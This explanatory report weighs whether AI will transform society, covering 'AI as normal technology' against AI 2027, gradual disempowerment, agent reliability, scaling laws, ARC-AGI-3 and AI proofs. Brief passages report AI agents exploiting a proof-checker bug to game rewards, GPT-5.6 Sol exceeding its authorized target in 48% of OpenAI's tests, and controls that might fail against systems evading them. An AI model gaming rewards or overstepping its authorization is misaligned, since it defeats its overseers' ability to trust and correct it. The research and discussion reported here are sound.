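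General agents still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The grading was based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an equally good alternative could have lost marks.

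What governments should watch depends on which kind of AI system matters most. If specialized tools are the main concern, monitoring the biggest training runs would miss them. Training AlphaFold 2 took thousands of times less computing power than training today's largest language models, and a university could build something similar. Governments would do better to watch specialized biological data, the release of design tools, and orders for custom-made DNA. If general models are the main concern, governments could watch the handful of companies that build nearly all the strongest ones, and results from trials in which novices use the models are a sensible warning sign. If the danger comes from a general agent using specialized tools, somebody would have to test the two together.

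In computer security, general models already deserve the most attention. General-purpose models helped find the PHP flaws, and tests of the companies' own unreleased models revealed the cryptographic weaknesses. So a few narrow abilities could be enough to transform society even if narrow systems turn out to matter little.

### Absorbing the shock, and harms that need to succeed only once

Skeptics argue that the rest of society limits the effect of narrow advances, partly for physical reasons. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in biomedicine, unlike mathematics, each test of an idea is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.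 Defenders also reduce some of the impact, as they seem to have done with PHP, and so do institutions when they require a year-long trial before a drug is sold.

The skeptics' case is strong for benefits, which have to be delivered repeatedly. A medicine transforms health only if it works in millions of patients and health systems keep providing it. But some harmful acts need to succeed only once. Suppose 100 groups attempt the same catastrophic attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 39%. A study of individual attempts could still find that AI made hardly any difference, because 99.5% of them would fail.

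The attempts may not be independent, though. If they all require a material that suppliers control well, a hundred attempts may be no more dangerous than one. Defenders also learn from failed attacks, so later groups may be less likely to succeed than the first.

Few harms are of this kind. Criminals break into computers every day, but most of the damage is limited because victims can restore their files and replace their passwords. A single success matters most when the harm spreads by itself or can't be reversed, as with a new contagious disease or a nuclear war. Even an engineered pandemic that killed a large share of humanity might not count as transformative, since the Black Death fell far short of Karnofsky's threshold by Muehlhauser's measures. A government could still reasonably make preventing such a pandemic a priority.

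## The view that use, not capability, decides the impact

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think AI's effect on society depends mostly on what happens once people start using it, rather than on the abilities it has beforehand, such as broad ability, skill at AI research or expertise in viruses or codes. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out this view. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way electricity and the internet did, and that it will remain a tool people can control. They don't mean that its effects will be small, and in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI could therefore be normal in this sense and still be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, but the change would take decades.

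### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as coding assistants. In the adoption stage, people and firms decide to use the products. In the last stage, which Narayanan now calls adaptation, organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Software firms have reached adoption. Narayanan speculates that during adaptation, companies might write their own software instead of buying it, but he thinks that kind of change takes decades and has barely begun.

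Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis and was least useful when the doctor hadn't noticed anything. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to be cautious, and regulators often require them to be.

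Products that learn from the real world also improve slowly. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement had to be safe on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for a system to fail before they can learn from the failure, and people may not want to be test subjects. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so each firm may have to go through the process itself.

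Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

### The electric motor

The main precedent for this view is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved them very little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work.

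This "unit drive" spread in the 1920s and allowed lighter, single-story factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Architects and engineers first had to work out the details for many industries and places. Antoine Buteau's *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Widespread use took about forty years. Productivity growth then accelerated by five percentage points in the decade after 1919, which David found was linked to the new motors.

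Factory electrification is better evidence that reorganization matters than that it takes forty years. Factory owners in 1900 had good reason to keep a sound building until it wore out, whereas AI runs on computers that most firms already have. New firms can organize themselves around AI from the start, and AI can help plan the reorganization. But firms still have to retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and faster computers do little to speed that up.

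### Why a capable agent may not be a useful one

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame slow adoption on a gap between capability and reliability. Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day for an airline and gets 90% right. If all the mistakes involve group bookings, the airline can give those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. If the mistakes could be in any request, somebody has to check all 1,000.

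Most benchmarks report only the 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan also worked on, measured the rest with twelve metrics based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The study used 26 of its airline tasks and dropped 24 others because of errors in the benchmark.

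| Aspect of reliability | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for every model, and often no better in larger models than in smaller ones |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Recent models' confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
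| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The main consistency measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks out of ten and always fails on the other three scores 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. Both are 70% accurate, but an airline could use only the first one unsupervised, and only on the seven tasks it always completes.

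Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of model releases in the study, but Narayanan says reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends also testing whether a system can recover from its mistakes.

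Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues used one agent setup for each. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. Greater capability might also close the gap eventually. If the second agent's chance of success rose from 70% to 95% on every task, its consistency would rise from 0.16 to 0.81. But the airline would still have 50 wrong refunds a day and wouldn't know which they were.

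Unreliable AI can still be very useful when a person checks its work, which helps explain why coding assistants spread so quickly. Narayanan thinks an agent can't yet be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings, and run without supervision all at once, though it can do any two of these. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By the bottleneck formula, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster.

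### How ordinary AI could erode human influence

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to notice problems and fix them, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also focus on how society uses AI, but they think widespread adoption could be a catastrophe even if no AI seizes power or suddenly becomes much more capable.

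They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its population healthy and educated. That reason would be much weaker if the government were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits instead. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that income, and strikes would become ineffective.

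Competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. A company that has a manager approve every purchase may lose business to a rival whose AI decides in seconds. The successful companies could then use their profits to lobby for looser rules and sway public opinion, so people who lost influence over the economy could also lose it over politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all of an economy's 100 units of income. The economy then grows tenfold, but their share falls to a fifth. With 200 units, they are twice as rich, but most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. That is relative disempowerment, and economic statistics could make it look like a golden age. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford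 necessities.

One objection is that people own the AI companies, so the other 800 units would also belong to somebody. A few owners would then gain the power that everyone else lost, which is a serious but different problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners might be unable to follow decisions made at such speed and scale, and that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

Testing a model before release would not reveal a badly designed hospital tool or a gradual loss of workers' bargaining power. Both views therefore focus on how people use AI, but their conclusions about the danger are opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor see every stage between the laboratory and society as a chance to intervene. They expect that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect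 competition to remove people from those same stages. They think that making each AI do what its developer intends would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

The disagreement depends partly on how much human supervision is worth. As long as AI makes costly mistakes, a company that employs people to check it can do better than one that doesn't. Once the delay from checking outweighs the gain in accuracy, competition favors companies that stop checking. The better reliability that Narayanan hopes for could therefore create the conditions that worry Kulveit and colleagues. Capability therefore still matters a great deal in their scenario, which requires machines that can outcompete people at nearly everything. That is close to the broad ability that other writers consider necessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that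 accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Narayanan shares some of their concern. He said in the keynote that if AI owned and ran companies, that would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI was aligned (acted as people intended). He thinks politics can prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because they think governments would face the same pressure to hand decisions to AI.

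### AI in the economic statistics

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly through the money companies spend on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model and estimated that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom in data centers, because most of the investment is spent on imports, which don't count toward American output. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and so more willing to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

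These effects come from demand, so they would exist even if the data centers turned out to be useless. They don't include any gains from using AI, and Furman considers the evidence for those gains "debatable and not large". He also cautions that his estimates come from a single model.

Other economists have looked for those gains in productivity. American output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, which some people attributed to AI. But output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment or when firms use existing equipment more intensively. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes both effects grew by just 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also found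 only small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. AI use was growing fast, but most firms used it lightly or not at all. The researchers completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models released that autumn.

Furman was somewhat more positive in a July interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He thought AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5%, in 28 years at 2.5% and in about seven years at 10%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that AI had raised productivity in some fields, but that the growth in American output per hour in 2024 and 2025 was not due to an "AI miracle".

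Average productivity can change little even when some firms change a lot. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot, while others have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it. If a tenth of the economy became 20% more productive and another tenth became 10% less productive, the total would rise by only 1%. Economists call this early dip the J-curve. The dip resembles what David found in electrified factories, but this explanation is hard to refute because disappointing figures can always be taken to mean that the gains are still to come.

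Employment has held up in some jobs that looked easy to automate. Narayanan reports that the number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about ten years ago that they would almost disappear within five years. Faster reading made scans cheaper, and hospitals ordered more of them. The number of human translators has stayed about the same, even though AI could translate almost as well as people nearly a decade ago.

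Narayanan and Kapoor would expect all of this. But people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade don't predict large economic effects until AI is much more capable, so the figures are only weak evidence for one view over the other.

### The fastest adopters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI changes the world, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals. General-purpose AI is easy to adopt because people can consult it much as they would an assistant.

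The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so little prevents them from using new models to speed up their own research. The resulting systems could then help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that having access to a technology is not the same as using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures may both be accurate, since "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis. In August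 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Hours of use can also be a misleading measure of impact. As the AI Futures Project points out, an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in one session. The point about aggressive users is strongest for armed forces, where a slow adopter may lose a war to a fast one. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in a theory of how AI will affect society.

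The AI Futures Project also doubts that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken decades because AI needs far more examples than people do, and that need could shrink. This argument is good for driving but weaker for knowledge that requires experiments on people or institutions, where a faster learner still has to wait for the results.

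Finally, the two sides disagree about whether AI can far outperform people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that the best human forecasters have kept improving, so there is no reason to think today's best are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can improve, but they compare AI working alone with people who use AI. If people using AI can match AI working alone, ordinary methods of control such as audits and monitoring may be enough. If they can't, as is already the case in chess, those methods may fail against a system that tries to evade them.

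### What would count as a break from normality

In November 2025, authors from both camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, and whatever AI can't do limits overall progress. Strong AGI could move to new tasks at least as well as people can.

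They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider their view to have failed if strong AGI were developed and used by then. They don't expect this, because they think AI can reach that level only through long experience in the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If strong AGI did arrive that gradually, their framework might still be useful along the way. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. They added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matched the best people in most jobs well before it could do nearly all of them.

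Both camps thought AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has already come close to a perfect score with an adapter. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicts that prediction, at least for mathematics, so even the camp that expected rapid progress was too cautious. But these results concern capability, so they don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about what happens after a capability exists.

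The camps also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or have power over government decisions, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to make rapid improvements in AI. They still disagree about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other forms of control can do much of what alignment is meant to do, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

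Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. In the September 2025 guide they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thought that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

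Speed may be a better thing to look for than a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be continuous but extremely fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no gaps but is too steep to ski down. If AI's abilities doubled in a year, then in six months, then in three, organizations could quickly fall behind, yet there would be no single moment at which Narayanan's condition failed. A condition based on speed would be easier to check. For example, the electric motor would stop being a good guide if hospitals, banks and factories reorganized around AI within five years instead of forty.

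## Whether today's model designs are enough, and what other designs would change

How soon hospitals and banks have to reorganize depends partly on how capable the present kind of AI can become. Nearly all the leading systems are transformers, which developers pre-train, refine by trial and reward, and then freeze, so using a model doesn't change its connections. Some researchers think this approach, with more computing power and steady refinement, will produce AI that can do almost any expert's job. Others think it lacks something that more computing power can't supply. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

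Whether today's model designs are enough matters more for some routes to transformative AI than for others. Models can already find serious software flaws, so that ability doesn't depend on a new design. But AI that replaces most workers or takes over all of AI research might require one, and nobody can predict when it would be invented.

### Why more of the same might be enough

The case for scaling starts from a regularity. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula to the results:

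L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of connections in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that no model can avoid, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the term with N by 0.46, and using ten times as much text multiplies the term with D by 0.52. Doing both takes about 100 times as much computing power and roughly halves the avoidable error.

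Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly developers could get that much. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms achieve about three times as much with the same computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. At that rate, the avoidable error would halve every two years.

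Spending growth looks like the least likely of the three trends to last, since no company can more than double its budget every year forever. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. Over four years, it would grow about 410-fold instead of 10,000-fold. By the formula, the effect on avoidable error would be smaller, with error falling to about 40% of today's level instead of 25%.

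It is much less clear how a given error relates to what a model can do. Suppose a job takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60%. Someone who looked only at finished jobs might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. Sarma and colleagues cite research suggesting that many apparent leaps come from this all-or-nothing scoring. That helps forecasters, but it doesn't tell them which jobs include a step the model will never learn.

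Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that language models will have used up humanity's high-quality public writing between 2026 and 2032. To make more training data, developers can have a model use extra computation on a problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on those. This works well for programs and proofs, but when answers can't be checked, repeated training on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

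Genewein and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies scaling up today's models, yet they report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI by itself. Of their four pathways from AGI to superintelligence (scaling, new designs, groups of agents and self-improvement), new designs are the hardest to forecast. They separate "evolutions" of the current approach, such as longer memory, from "paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a change is needed. Large research teams are already working on the evolutions, whereas a paradigm shift would probably come only after those had stopped producing gains.

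Sarma and colleagues also describe a stronger form of the skeptical view, in which current models can't invent the designs that would replace them. If so, automated AI research would stall when it needed a new design, and people would have to supply it.

### What the critics would add

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks systems that produce text one word at a time can't reach human-level intelligence, because they have no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no real ability to plan. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

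LeCun's remedy is a system that learns mainly by watching. His "joint embedding predictive architecture" (JEPA) turns the present scene into a compact description, turns the later scene into another, and learns to predict the second from the first. For a video of a hand pushing a glass of water across a table, the descriptions can keep the position of the glass and leave out the ripples and reflections, which would take up most of the capacity of a model that tried to predict every pixel of the next frame. Training has to penalize descriptions that contain too little information, because otherwise the system could make its predictions perfect but useless by describing every scene in the same way. To plan, the system generates several series of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the outcomes, takes the first step of the best series and then observes the scene again.

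Meta tested part of this idea in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). It trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then direct robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, without any training data from those laboratories. Training on video can apparently supply some of the physical knowledge that robots otherwise need many demonstrations to learn. But the tasks were simple, and the strongest systems in programming and mathematics are still language models. LeCun himself said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and perhaps much longer.

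David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system that learns from people's writing can't go far beyond what people know. They want agents that act for months or years, observe what happens, and learn from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of their answers. A health assistant, for example, could read someone's fitness tracker and change its advice over a year based on how well they slept. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

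This is closer to current practice than LeCun's plan is, because developers already train models by trial and reward. The differences are the length of the experience and the source of the reward, which is the weak point. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents warned the others, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. A fitness tracker is far easier to fool than a proof checker, which is about as clear a source of reward as exists. Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback should keep adjusting which measurements count, but this helps only if the user notices the problem.

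Other researchers focus on the fact that models are frozen after training. A new employee may be of little use for the first month but indispensable after two years. A frozen model can keep notes about a job, but it doesn't otherwise improve at it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written advice.

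Developers could let a model keep changing its connections, but training on a new job tends to overwrite the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed a partial cure in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. During training on a new task, the model tries to minimize:

error on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

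Here θ_i is the strength of connection *i*, θ_i* is its strength after the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Connections that the old task hardly used can change freely, while important ones stay close to where they were. But after enough tasks, nearly every connection is important to at least one of them, so few can still change freely.

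### The results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing these complaints directly. It consists of games that players get no instructions for. In each game, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a handful of controls. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, so a system that tries everything scores low.

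The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it came out in March, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The Foundation argued that models could reason well only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers. If so, these games should have been very hard for them.

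They didn't stay hard for long. The scores below come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results* (both from ARC Prize), and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
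| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes the history when it gets too long. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

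Memory explains much of the difference between the two columns. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had struggled partly because the test software threw away its earlier reasoning. But private reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-6 Astra rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none". A fuller record of what it had seen and done was probably a large part of that gain.

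The software around a model can also supply much of what LeCun says is missing. Zeng and colleagues made GPT-5.6 Sol write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model itself. A program that predicts what each action will do is a world model, even though a language model wrote it. GPT-6 Astra produced something similar without that help, by keeping track of objects and rules in its own shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for years that AI should not rely on neural networks alone and needs explicit models built from symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra's result "extraordinarily" vindicating but doubted that the ability would prove robust.

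So language models can almost certainly explore, plan and build a model of an unfamiliar environment. But the environments were very orderly. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing moves until the player does, and every game has an end. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. LeCun's example of that complexity would be something like a kitchen, where a program of a few hundred lines can't describe what happens to spilled milk.

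Developers may also have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation suspects that companies, perhaps unintentionally, trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its older tests. Google's Gemini 3 once used those tests' color numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which test it was taking. The official ARC-AGI-3 games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes them harder to train for, but companies could have generated thousands of their own games between March and September. Results from smaller models suggest that being good at puzzles doesn't automatically make a model good at exploration. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the older ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

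The claim that frozen models can't learn on the job is still plausible in a weaker form. Astra learned each game without any change to its connections, so models can learn more through notes and memory than many critics expected. But a person needs about 20 minutes at most to play one of these games. Nobody knows whether a model could use notes to learn what a person learns in two years in an accounts department, where people never write down much of what they learn.

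### What the proofs add

Mathematics offers a harder test of whether models can go beyond what people know. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without knowing whether the mathematics fully made sense. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. However, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind the proof. The proof settles half of a famous prize problem. The other half, which concerns the smallest mass such a theory allows, was still open in late November.

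A month later OpenAI released an AI proof about multiplying large grids of numbers, which computers do constantly. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the grids takes 8 times as much work. Decades of research had brought that down to about 5.2 times in theory. The proof shows that the true figure is about 4.8, because the work grows with the width raised to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

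The system proved that many experts had guessed wrong, which it would be unlikely to do if it could only rearrange accepted opinion. Its result also rules out every possible faster method. Together with the Yang–Mills proof, the result refutes the claim that language models can't produce important new knowledge.

But both results, like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, come from a field where answers can be checked exactly, so the Foundation's point about checkable work still holds. People had also stated both problems precisely long before. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. The team's next test, due in early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

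Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper version of this limit, which they call the "abstraction barrier". They think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but only text written before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. People formed those ideas over centuries by observing the world and testing what they thought they saw. Today's models get them ready-made from their training text. The 2026 proofs used concepts that mathematicians and physicists had already developed, so they do not refute this hypothesis.

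However, that may matter little for whether AI transforms society. Accountants, nurses and most scientists spend their careers using concepts that others invented. An AI that never invented one could still do most of the world's work, and it could certainly break codes. The barrier would matter most to people who expect AI research to keep accelerating through many generations.

In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Elon Musk, for example, had taken Astra's early results as a sign of the Singularity. Marcus is right that a system can be superhuman at proofs and poor at running a shop. But skeptics have sometimes made the same mistake by treating one failed test as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

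Another reason for caution about what today's designs have achieved is that outsiders know little about how GPT-6 Astra works inside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which sounds like the usual approach. But if OpenAI has also added a new kind of memory without saying so, the model's results partly support the people who said today's designs were missing something.

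### How design could change the danger

Two systems with the same abilities might pose very different risks if their designs differ, but design isn't the only influence on risk. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, both are the same general kind of system, so most of the difference may come from training.

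The most ambitious proposal is to build AI that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described it with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data, with a probability for each. The other would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

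P(answer) = Σ P(answer, if the theory is true) × P(theory, given the data)

Suppose someone asks whether a change to a power station's software would cause a blackout. The risk is 1% under one theory, which has a probability of 80%, and 50% under another, which has a probability of 20%. The system would answer 10.8%, whereas one that used only the most likely theory would answer 1%. The system would also treat human writing as evidence to explain. If a company claims on its website that a drug is safe, the system would try to explain why the company wrote this, which could be because the drug is safe or because the company wants to sell it.

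The obvious objection to systems that only give advice is that agents will beat them commercially, as Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to read its suggestion, and it may become more intelligent because it can choose which data to gather and which calculations to make. The market seems to support his argument. OpenAI advertises Astra's ability to fill in forms, update customer records and test software, all of which require it to act.

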